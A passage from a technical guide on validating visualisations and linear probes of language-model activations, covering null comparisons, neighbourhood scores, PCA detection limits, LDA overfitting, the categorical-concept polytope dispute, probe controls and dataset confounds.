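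No scaling method is right for every dataset. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation brought cosine similarities closest to human judgments of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had high variance. De Bodt and colleagues warn that running PCA first can affect the plot, especially if it discards much of the variance. A sensible approach is to choose one procedure in advance, give the reason, and show the result of one alternative. If the two plots show different structure, that structure depends on how the data were prepared.

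### Fix the starting layout and vary the rest

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that the starting layout strongly affects how faithful the plot is. They also cite a recommendation to start from the top principal components. A fixed start makes plots easier to compare, but it can also make them look alike for reasons unrelated to the data. t-SNE may then give almost the same plot with every seed, so a better test of stability includes some runs from random starts and some that leave out a random tenth of the texts.

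The neighbour setting needs to vary over a wide range, such as perplexities of 5, 15, 30, 50 and 100. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving technical settings, such as optimisation settings, at their defaults in most cases. They also suggest drawing the points in random order, because otherwise the class drawn last can cover the others.

A paper should include all the runs, either in the main text or in an appendix. A count such as "the classes formed separate groups in 14 of 20 runs" gives readers much more information than the best-looking plot. The criterion for "separate groups" has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise the count is still a judgment by eye.

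### Run null comparisons

A null comparison repeats the analysis on data that lack the structure in question. Three are useful here.

A **shuffled-label test** keeps the points where they are, reassigns the labels at random, and recomputes a score such as the share of neighbours with the same label. If m of T shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (m + 1)/(T + 1). When the data contains groups that share a label, the labels must be shuffled by group. For example, if all the reviews of one film have the same label and reviews cluster by film, neighbours will share labels whether or not the model represents sentiment. Shuffling the labels of individual reviews would make this agreement look significant, but reassigning labels film by film would not.

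**Gaussian data with the same covariance.** Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activation vectors and x̄ their mean. Each artificial point is

g = x̄ + (1/√(n − 1)) Σᵢ εᵢ(xᵢ − x̄),

with new random numbers εᵢ from a standard normal distribution for each point. The artificial points have the same mean and covariance as the real ones, on average, but come from a single cloud. If they also break into islands at the same settings, the islands in the real plot are not evidence of clusters. If they don't, the real data differ from a Gaussian in some way, which could be clusters but could also be duplicates or a few outliers. Two similar plots do not count against a linear concept, since classes with means 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions would also look like one cloud.

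One check is to run the same texts through **an untrained copy of the model** with random weights. This copy still gives different words different vectors. In the film-review template from Tigges and colleagues, prompts with "incredible" and prompts with "horrible" could therefore form separate clusters at the adjective without any training. Clusters that appear in both the trained and untrained networks may reflect wording, so they are poor evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment.

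### Score the neighbourhoods

Trustworthiness is a common measure of how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods. It penalises intruders, which are points among the k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the original data. In the form that Choi and Weber use, it is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ(j) − k),

where n is the number of points, j runs over the intruders near point i, and rᵢ(j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the original data. If j is the 40th nearest point to i in the original data and k = 15, it adds 25 to the sum. A plot without intruders scores 1.

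High scores are less impressive than they look, because even a completely random layout of 2,000 points scores about 0.5 with k = 15. If 10 of every point's 15 neighbours in the plot are false neighbours, each with a rank of 115 in the original data, the score is still 0.97. The plot keeps only a third of the true neighbours in this case, so that share is worth reporting too. De Bodt and colleagues point out that such scores are hard to interpret on their own because nobody knows the best possible score for a given dataset. The score of the Gaussian comparison gives at least one reference point.

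Trustworthiness ignores the labels, so it can't show whether the plot represents the concept accurately. To check that, one can compute the share of each point's nearest neighbours in activation space that have the same label as the point. The share expected by chance depends on the class sizes. It is about 50% for two equal classes and 68% for an 80–20 split (0.8² + 0.2²). Repeating the calculation with the plotted positions shows whether the plot exaggerates or hides the agreement. If 60% of neighbours share a label in activation space and 90% do in the plot, the plot makes the classes look much more distinct than they are.

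Another check is to plot the distance between each pair of points in the original space against their distance in the t-SNE or UMAP plot, as Amirani (2026) does in the bachelor's thesis *A Unified Toolkit for Evaluating Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques*. This check matters mainly for authors who want to discuss distances between clusters.

### A worked case: maps of emotions

Choi and Weber applied several of these checks in their April 2026 study, which found a V-shaped arrangement of emotions. Each point represents an emotion rather than a single text. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled, and averaged the activations over each prompt. They kept only the comments that the model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Mistral 7B. This left enough data for 20 emotions in Gemma and 16 in Mistral.

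For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier and used its held-out accuracy as the distance between them. They then drew maps with classical scaling, Isomap and UMAP. Classical scaling places the points so that straight-line distances match the given ones as closely as possible. Isomap does the same with distances measured along a graph of neighbours, so it can unroll a curved shape. For UMAP, they tried 3 to 12 neighbours at each layer and kept the setting with the highest trustworthiness score. This rule doesn't use the emotion names or the expected shape, so it is much safer than choosing by eye.

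They tested the maps against human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing emotion words are. They rotated and rescaled each map to fit the ratings as well as possible, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with the emotion names shuffled. The shuffled maps could be rotated just as freely, so rotation alone would not make the real names fit better than the shuffled ones. The table shows how many layers matched the ratings at the 5% level.

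| Model | Layers | Classical scaling | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 36 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 |

Chance alone would account for about two layers in each of the first two models and four in the third. The match with human ratings is therefore convincing, but UMAP was no better overall than classical scaling at showing it.

Isomap did no better than classical scaling in two dimensions either. Its average trustworthiness was lower by 0.001 in Gemma and 0.024 in Mistral. In one dimension, it was higher by 0.155 and 0.099, which Choi and Weber attribute to Isomap unrolling the V. The comparison favours Isomap because they chose its neighbour setting to maximise trustworthiness, and classical scaling has no such setting. But Isomap had the same advantage in two dimensions and still did no better, so the gain in one dimension is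 probably real.

The shuffled names were essential here. In Gemma, the classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, so the 20 emotions were nearly equidistant. Their variation was spread over about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19 for 20 points. t-SNE and UMAP plots are least stable when points are nearly equidistant. Because no two-dimensional map can show most of this variation either, the evidence that the maps are meaningful comes from the ratings rather than from how the maps look.

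The linear classifiers tested whether emotions are linearly separable. The distances came from those classifiers, so the maps are not independent evidence of separability.

### What a checked plot can support

These checks protect against hand-picked settings, accidents of a single run, dominant coordinates and chance patterns, but they don't fully protect against a confounded dataset, such as one in which the positive texts are also longer. They also can't establish a linear direction from which points are neighbours. The impostor dataset that Bergam and colleagues built from cell measurements would pass every neighbour score that the original data pass. In the example with four clusters, one sentiment direction shared across tones gives the same neighbours as two perpendicular ones.

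A well-checked plot could support a statement such as this: "At layer 16, near neighbours among film reviews had the same sentiment label 71% of the time, compared with 50% when labels were shuffled by film and 53% in an untrained copy of the model. Reviews with the same label formed visible groups in 18 of 20 t-SNE runs."

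## PCA and other linear projections

Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, linear projections such as PCA guarantee that if a straight line separates two classes in the plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in activation space.

### From a line in the plot to a hyperplane

By the earlier formula for linear maps, each line in the plot has a matching hyperplane in activation space, and every point lies on the same side of both. If a line classifies 94% of the plotted points correctly, its hyperplane classifies the same 94% correctly. The best hyperplane for those points is therefore at least as accurate as the best line in the plot.

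Classes that overlap in a linear projection can still be linearly separable in the full space. For example, a plane separates the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), but a plot of their first two coordinates puts both on the same spot. Overlap in a linear plot is evidence about only one of infinitely many planes, which is why the instruction vectors of Bigoulaeva and colleagues could overlap in an LDA plot and still be distinguishable with a probe.

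The guarantee applies only to the vectors that were projected, which are sometimes not the raw activations. Many researchers first scale each activation vector to length 1. A line in the resulting plot corresponds to w·h + b‖h‖ = 0 in the original space. Unless b is zero, this is a cone rather than a hyperplane, so the claim of linear structure should be about the scaled vectors.

Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to individual activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA but plotted averages over many texts to reduce clutter. In these plots, the outputs of attention components (which move information between tokens) and of MLPs (which process each token separately) occupy different regions. A line between the regions would correspond to a hyperplane separating the averages in the original space, but the individual vectors could still overlap. The UMAP plot in the same work shows individual vectors, also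 in distinct regions, but a line in a UMAP plot doesn't correspond to a hyperplane in the original space. A linear probe trained on the individual vectors would show whether a hyperplane separates them.

### Choosing the plane

PCA has no settings to tune, so it is a good first look. Its axes are the leading eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix. Most software subtracts the mean vector first. Ning and colleagues skipped this step to keep the origin in place, but the first component can then simply point towards the average activation.

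A projection onto the difference in means uses the labels to set the horizontal axis, which is the candidate concept direction. The vertical axis can be any perpendicular direction, such as the first principal component of the data once the candidate direction is removed. Once someone has a candidate direction, this plot is useful for checking how much the classes overlap along it, or whether lukewarm reviews fall between negative and enthusiastic ones. Fitting the axis on formal texts and plotting casual ones also gives a quick check of whether the two kinds of text share the direction.

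LDA finds the direction with the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. For two classes, this direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, which separates them best under the assumptions described earlier. LDA gives at most k − 1 axes for k classes, so two classes give only one.

The LDA axis and the difference in means can point in very different directions. Suppose the class means differ by (10, 1), and the spread within each class has a standard deviation of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. Along the difference in means, the classes overlap almost completely, and the best threshold classifies only 52% of points correctly. The LDA axis lies almost entirely along the second coordinate and separates the classes almost perfectly, although it is at about 84° to the difference in means. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026)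 proves a general version of this, in which the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out are almost perpendicular. If both vectors must have lengths close to 1, they have to point in similar directions.

The Grand Tour, a method from 1985, smoothly rotates the data in the full space and projects them onto the screen, eventually showing every possible linear projection. It is useful when the viewer doesn't know which view is needed, and it works for up to perhaps ten dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random plane captures almost none of any given direction. If two classes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their centers are 4 apart, the centers would typically appear about 0.09 apart on the screen. One remedy is to keep the top ten principal components and tour those. Both steps are linear, so a line on the screen still corresponds to a hyperplane in activation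 space.

### How PCA finds or misses a concept

The earlier example had 1,000 points from each of two classes in 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every coordinate and class means 4 apart. A plot that preserved each point's nearest neighbours would show the two classes mixed in one cloud. Each class mean lies 2 units from the midpoint between them, so the concept adds a variance of 2² = 4 along the concept direction.

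PCA has to find this direction among many spurious ones. With only 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even pure noise has some direction with a sample variance of about 5.9, although the true variance is 1 everywhere. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical result for data with one strong direction. Let γ = d/n be the number of dimensions divided by the number of points, and let ω be the variance that the direction adds to noise of variance 1. In the limit of large d and n, PCA detects the direction only if ω exceeds √γ. Above this threshold, the squared cosine between the first component and the true direction is

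(1 − γ/ω²) / (1 + γ/ω).

Here γ is 2.048, so the threshold is about 1.43, well below the concept's value of 4. The squared cosine is 0.872/1.512 ≈ 0.58, so the cosine is about 0.76. The difference in means, which uses all 2,000 labels, reached only 0.81.

Along the first component, the class centres lie 0.76 × 2 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. The plot would therefore show two overlapping clouds, and a line between them would classify about 94% of the points correctly. (The formula assumes Gaussian data, while two classes form two humps, but *Subject clustering by IF-PCA and several recent methods* treats two-class data as the same kind of one-direction signal.)

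A weaker concept can disappear completely. If the means are 2 apart, the concept adds a variance of only 1, which is below the threshold for 2,000 points. *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that below the threshold, the first component becomes perpendicular to the true direction in the limit. The best hyperplane still classifies 84% of points correctly, and the difference in means, estimated from the same 2,000 points, classifies about 72% of new points correctly. With 8,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.72, and the first component has a cosine of about 0.57 with the concept direction. According to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), a dataset of fixed size has no sharp cutoff, only a growing chance of losing the direction.

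More data does not help if other features vary more than the concept. If the means are again 4 apart but two unrelated features, such as topic and text length, each add a variance of 25 in their own direction, the first two components follow these features and the concept drops to the third. The classes then lie on top of each other in a two-dimensional plot. The best hyperplane still classifies 97.7% of points correctly, and a classifier based on the difference in means still gets about 94% of new points right.

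A plot of the first component against the third would show the two classes. In one experiment, Ning and colleagues guarded against missing such a separation by plotting all 15 pairs of the first six components. They also found that activations in later layers are so large that they hide every other difference in a PCA plot of all the layers together, so they scaled the vectors to length 1. Variance in a language model's activations often reflects uninteresting properties such as layer depth.

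### The digit classifier

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) includes an early comparison of linear and nonlinear views. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger trained a small network for 99 epochs, or passes through the training data, to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded its ten outputs, the probabilities it gives to the digits 0 to 9. The network learned eight of the digits early on, but did not start to recognise 1 until epoch 14 or 7 until epoch 21.

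They plotted the outputs around these epochs with t-SNE, UMAP and a version of t-SNE designed to keep successive plots alike. Both changes were hard to see. On close inspection, the UMAP plot showed the cluster of 1s turning into a tentacle between epochs 13 and 14, but all the other points had moved as well. Even after epoch 30, when the network had begun to stabilise, the t-SNE and UMAP plots still looked quite different from one epoch to the next.

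For the linear view, the user assigns each of the ten digits a position in the plane. An image that the network classifies as 7 with full confidence appears at the position for 7, and one split evenly between 1 and 7 appears halfway between the two. The projection stays fixed over the epochs, so a point moves only if the network's output for that image changes. The 1s visibly move at epoch 14 and the 7s at epoch 21.

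A similar network for clothing shows why halfway points matter. It confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, and the linear view placed these images in a triangle with one type of shoe at each corner. In later epochs, most of the confused images lay along the edges, so the network usually confused two types rather than all three. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates a three-way confusion. t-SNE split the shoes into separate clusters. UMAP isolated the three types but didn't show whether the confusion was two-way or three-way.

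The comparison makes the linear method look somewhat better than it is. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger steered the view by hand and knew which digits to look for, and a simple graph of the error for each digit shows the same two epochs. The data also had only ten dimensions, each with an obvious meaning. PCA would have been little use even on this data, because the ten classes were about equally common and the first two components were little better than the third. The researchers still prefer t-SNE or UMAP for finding groups.

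### When the labels create the separation

PCA doesn't use the labels, so it cannot fit them. The difference in means and LDA are computed from the labels, and in high dimensions they can separate groups of points even when the labels were assigned at random.

If we draw 2,000 points from a single cloud of noise in 4,096 dimensions and label a random half "positive", sampling noise alone puts the averages of the two halves about √8.2 ≈ 2.9 apart, by the earlier calculation. If we then project the points onto the line through these averages, a cut at the midpoint classifies 92% of them correctly. With only 100 points per label, the averages are 9 apart and the plot shows two clouds with a clear gap.

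When there are fewer points than dimensions, LDA can find a direction that projects all the "positive" points to one value and all the others to another, whatever the labels are. The table compares the methods on 2,000 points, once with two real classes 4 apart and once with random labels on pure noise. The LDA row uses the shortest vector that projects each class to a single value.

| Axis | Real classes: points used to fit it | Real classes: new points | Random labels: points used to fit it | Random labels: new points |
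|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 94% | 94% | about 50% | 50% |
| Difference in means | 99% | 95% | 92% | 50% |
| LDA | 100% | 88% | 100% | 50% |

For the real classes, the difference in means correctly classifies 99% of the points used to compute it, more than the 97.7% of new points that the best possible rule gets right. LDA produces the best-looking plot but is the least accurate on new points. Shrinking the estimated covariance towards a simpler one reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

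The solution is to fit the axis on some texts and plot others. A line that separates the labels in the plot still guarantees a separating hyperplane in the original space, but now for points that had no influence on the axis. Choosing among many principal components by how well they split the labels also fits the labels, so it requires held-out points too.

### The dispute over orthogonal concepts and polytopes

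A dispute about word categories was largely about this trap. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The stored vectors, called unembedding vectors, are part of the model's weights rather than activations, but they have the same number of dimensions as the final activation vector.

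In their theory, adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. This requires all animal words to have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words to share a different one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a triangle, and larger sets of categories form polytopes, the equivalent shapes in more dimensions.

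To test this on Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, Park and colleagues first applied a whitening transformation, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that the vocabulary as a whole has variance 1 in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each category with a form of LDA and plotted the words on planes through these vectors. The words appeared where the theory predicted, with right angles between levels of the hierarchy and a cluster of words at each corner of the triangle.

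Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects. They got similar right angles and polytopes, even though these categories should not have that structure. Replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones also gave similar pictures for the animal categories. They attribute these results to the whitening and the number of dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular, and two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/√2,048 ≈ 0.02.

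The way the axes were fitted explains the nonsense polytopes well. Suppose a nonsense category's 100 whitened word vectors are pure noise and its axis is their average. Each word makes up a hundredth of that average, enough to place it about √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary along the axis. Three such categories have nearly perpendicular axes, so their words form three clusters at the corners of a triangle. New words from one of these categories would land near zero on that category's axis.

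Golechha and colleagues also plotted emotion words. They expected "joy" words to have negative values on the sadness axis, since joy and sadness are opposites, but found them near zero. This is weaker evidence against the theory, because Park and colleagues' definition gives every word outside a category a value of zero, so joy words should be near zero on the sadness axis. The result does show that opposites can look like unrelated concepts in the transformed space, which Golechha and colleagues consider a serious drawback for steering a model from sadness to joy.

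The ICLR 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper has controls that answer much of the objection. It covers 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, the researchers fitted the vector on 70% of the words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members fell to about 0, so a nonsense category would fail this test.

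Testing the right angles required a different control. Park and colleagues measured the cosine between a parent vector, such as "animal", and the child vector minus the parent vector. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy. If all category vectors were merely perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in high dimensions tend to be, this cosine would be about −0.7 for a child and parent of equal length, because subtracting the parent from an unrelated vector leaves one that points partly away from the parent. Park and colleagues confirmed that the cosine is far from 0 when they use a random category as the parent, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the result.

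Overlapping word lists can produce right angles even when the vectors are noise. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so its vector is included in both averages. Suppose the mammal list has N₁ words, the animal list has N, and all the vectors are independent noise with squared length d. The dot product of the two averages is then N₁ × d/(N₁N) = d/N, which is also the squared length of the animal average. The difference between the averages is therefore perpendicular to the animal average, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues did get right angles from shuffled vectors when they used the complete lists.

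To reduce this overlap, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category. By the same calculation, noise should now give a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, and −0.19 when it has a third as many. The shuffled vectors gave values around −0.2, while the real vectors stayed close to 0. The words that the two lists do not share must therefore have something in common, which is good evidence that the trained vectors reflect the hierarchy.

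The pictures are still weak evidence. The published two- and three-dimensional plots use vectors fitted on all the words, including the ones plotted. The polytopes also mean little, because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms the corners of one. The right angles depend on the whitening and disappear when Park and colleagues measure ordinary angles between the original unembedding vectors.

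They also report that, on average, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raises the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changes the difference between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But each change is the dot product of the direction with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so this is another linear projection, and the direction was again fitted on all the words. Across individual mammal-reptile pairs, the change has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the direction leaves the odds between them nearly unchanged only on average.

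The whitening method works only at the model's final layer and only for concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore studies intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but give a simpler explanation for it. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that if this tendency falls steadily with distance in a regular tree, the principal components of word vectors learned from co-occurrence separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence,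 and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

One example hierarchy has organisms at the top, plants and animals below, and then flowers, trees, birds and fish. In the idealised theory, the first component reflects only how general a word is, so it puts plants and animals in the same place. The second separates the plant branch from the animal branch. The flower–tree and bird–fish splits have equal variance, so PCA can return any mixture of the two as its third and fourth components. A component that seems meaningless on its own may therefore belong to a pair that represents two clear distinctions. The approximate right angles also follow from the word statistics, so they are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

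## Linear probes and the controls they need

Classes are linearly separable if a hyperplane divides them, so the direct test is to search for one in the full activation space. A linear probe does this without first projecting the activations onto a plane. Its score can still mislead, because a hyperplane can fit meaningless labels, and even one that reflects real structure can separate texts by something other than the concept.

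### From labelled texts to a held-out score

The test starts with labelled texts and one activation vector per text, from a fixed layer and token position. About a fifth of the texts go into a test set that is not used to fit the probe. Texts from the same source belong on the same side of this split. If reviews of one film appear on both sides, the probe can learn that this film's reviews are positive, which will inflate its test score. Prompts built from one template cause the same problem.

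Most researchers then fit a logistic regression, which turns w·h + b into a probability:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training minimises the sum of −ln(probability of the correct label) over the training texts, plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The penalty matters in high dimensions. If some hyperplane separates the training points perfectly, doubling its w and b makes every correct label more probable, so without a penalty the weights would grow as long as training continued. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, in which they divide the training texts into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored once.

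The difference in means is a simpler probe, with nothing to tune except the cut-off. It fails when the classes spread widely along the line between their means, as in the earlier example where it scored 52% and LDA almost 100%. Reporting both probes takes little effort, and a large gap between their scores suggests that the concept lies in a low-variance direction.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, followed most of this procedure. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and recorded activations at 29 levels of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose both the penalty and the layer by cross-validation within the training set, and ran the chosen probe on the test set only once. At layer 11, it scored 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on the test set, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to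 layer 17 and fell towards the end of the network, so layer 11 scored highest but is not a special location.

A probe's accuracy also needs a confidence interval. For an accuracy p on n independent test texts, the approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With 800 test texts, an accuracy of 63.6% has an interval of 60–67%. If the texts come in groups, this interval is too narrow. For example, if the 800 texts were reviews of 40 films, and the probe classified either all of a film's reviews correctly or all of them incorrectly, there would be only 40 independent results and the interval would be 49–79%.

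The bootstrap estimates a 95% confidence interval for a probe's score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple version, which draws a new test set from the old one at random with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this 1,000 times, and drops the 25 lowest and 25 highest values. If the texts are grouped by film, each draw should take all of a film's texts together.

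### Why training accuracy proves nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ ways of splitting n points into two labelled classes can be separated without error by a hyperplane. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof. Let C(n, m) be the number of separable labellings when the hyperplane has m adjustable weights. In d dimensions, m = d + 1, because the offset b adds one weight. The points must be in general position, with no accidental linear relations such as three points on one line in a plane.

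Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so C(n, m − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

C(n + 1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1),

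and repeated use of this rule, starting from C(1, m) = 2, gives

C(n, m) = 2 [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1) ].

For four points in a plane, n = 4 and m = 3, and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. For the centres of the four clusters in the earlier example, the two missing labellings are XOR and its reverse.

When n is at most m, the sum includes every term and equals 2ⁿ. A hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, including random ones. With more points, the share of labellings it can fit falls slowly at first and then very fast, from 98.5% for 8,000 points to exactly half for 8,194 and 1.2% for 8,400. A probe's 100% training accuracy on 2,000 reviews is therefore no evidence that the activations encode sentiment.

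Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count of linearly separable labellings to data on lower-dimensional structures, where the count depends on how many dimensions the pieces of the data span. If activations varied in only 100 directions, a perfect fit to 2,000 of them would be strong evidence that the labels were not random. But even slight variation in the other directions restores general position, and a probe with large enough weights can use that variation to separate the labels. Measuring accuracy on held-out activations avoids the need to settle whether the activations are in general position.

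### Controls

Held-out accuracy rules out pure memorising of the training texts, but a probe can also generalise for reasons unrelated to the claim.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck, including luck in choosing a layer | Held-out score above chance |
| Control task: one random label per word, film or template | The probe recognises the source and remembers its label | Score close to the real one |
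| Untrained network | The input and the architecture are enough | Score close to the real one |
| Input embeddings | Single words already separate the classes | Score as high as at later layers |
| Word counts | The vocabulary predicts the label | Score close to the real one |
| New topics and formats | The probe detects something that accompanied the concept in training | Large drop |

A shuffled-label control should repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. With 100 test texts and no signal, the best of 32 independent layers reaches an accuracy of about 0.6. The control should also average over many shuffles, because a single shuffle can score far from chance. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, reports a gap of 0.73 between real and shuffled accuracy on a balanced two-class task. Real accuracy cannot exceed 1, so shuffled accuracy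 was at most 0.27, far below chance. The average over many shuffles would have been close to 0.5, and so would the gap.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced **control tasks** for probes that predict a word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the construction with the word "walk". A probe may label "walk" a verb by memorising the word rather than by using grammatical information. The control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech, so "walk" has the same random label wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

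Low selectivity is hard to interpret because activations do contain the word's identity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but it ranked best in the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control.

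A control works better when it tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and label but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For film reviews, the equivalent controls would assign one random label to each film and shuffle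 the real labels within each film.

One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network, because random weights can preserve a lot of linear information. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a simulation in which two hidden numbers passed through 256 random cosine functions and then a small network. With about 100 units, a linear readout of the untrained network recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Predicting the network's features from the two numbers did distinguish untrained from trained networks. In networks with 1,024 units, the numbers linearly explained about 20% of the variance in the features before training, and 99% after training with a strong weight penalty.

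Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the term "linear world model" for a network whose features vary mostly with the factors in question. This condition is much stronger than separability, and no single concept in a language model is likely to meet it. Their result is still a good reason to report the probe's score on an untrained network and to compare that score with trivial baselines. In one well-known study of a game-playing network, the probe on an untrained copy scored 34–37%, while a rule that ignored the network scored 62%, so beating the untrained score alone would mean little.

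Leung probed Gemma 3 1B for sentiment using template prompts that contained positive or negative adjectives. None of the test adjectives appeared in training, yet accuracy was already 100% at layer 0, the input embedding, before the network had done any processing. Different words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings.

Leung then changed the label to the sentiment after negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive. This label is the XOR of the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not". Accuracy was 50% at layer 0, rose to 88% by layer 5 and reached 100% by layer 8. So in this case the network does build a direction for an XOR, and that direction is absent from its input. The test set had only 64 prompts from fixed templates. Even if the prompts were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%.

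Word counts give a similar baseline without using the network. In the emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, a classifier using weighted word counts scored 54.6%, so the relevant margin for the 63.6% probe is 9 points rather than 54. The baseline should be the strongest available. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared four text-only inputs for detecting unsafe prompts: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The character sequences worked best.

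If a word-count baseline predicts sentiment perfectly, the activations may still be linearly separable by sentiment, but that separability doesn't show that the model computes anything beyond the words.

### When the classes come from different datasets

Researchers often take the examples of a concept from one dataset and the counterexamples from another. The datasets then differ in length, punctuation, vocabulary and format as well as in the concept, and a probe can separate them using any of these differences.

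Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the positive and negative means are 4 apart along a concept direction, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Suppose also that all the positive texts come from dataset A and all the negative ones from dataset B, and that the two datasets are 16 apart along a perpendicular style direction. The difference in means is then 4 along the concept direction and 16 along the style direction, so a probe that uses it relies mostly on style. The probe still classifies more than 99.999% of new texts from the same two datasets correctly. A plot that preserves neighbours shows two clean clusters, because about 99% of each point's nearest neighbours share its label.

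A positive text in the style of dataset B lies 2 units to the positive side of the midpoint and 8 units to the B side. Its projection onto the learned direction is (2 × 4 − 8 × 16)/16.5 ≈ −7.3, which is 7.3 standard deviations on the wrong side, so the probe classifies practically every such text as negative. The plot and the held-out score therefore agree, and both reflect the style.

The remedy is to collect all four combinations of concept and style in equal numbers. The style difference then cancels from the difference in means, and the best hyperplane classifies the concept correctly 97.7% of the time. A neighbour plot of this balanced dataset would look worse, with two clusters, one for each style, and both concept labels mixed in each.

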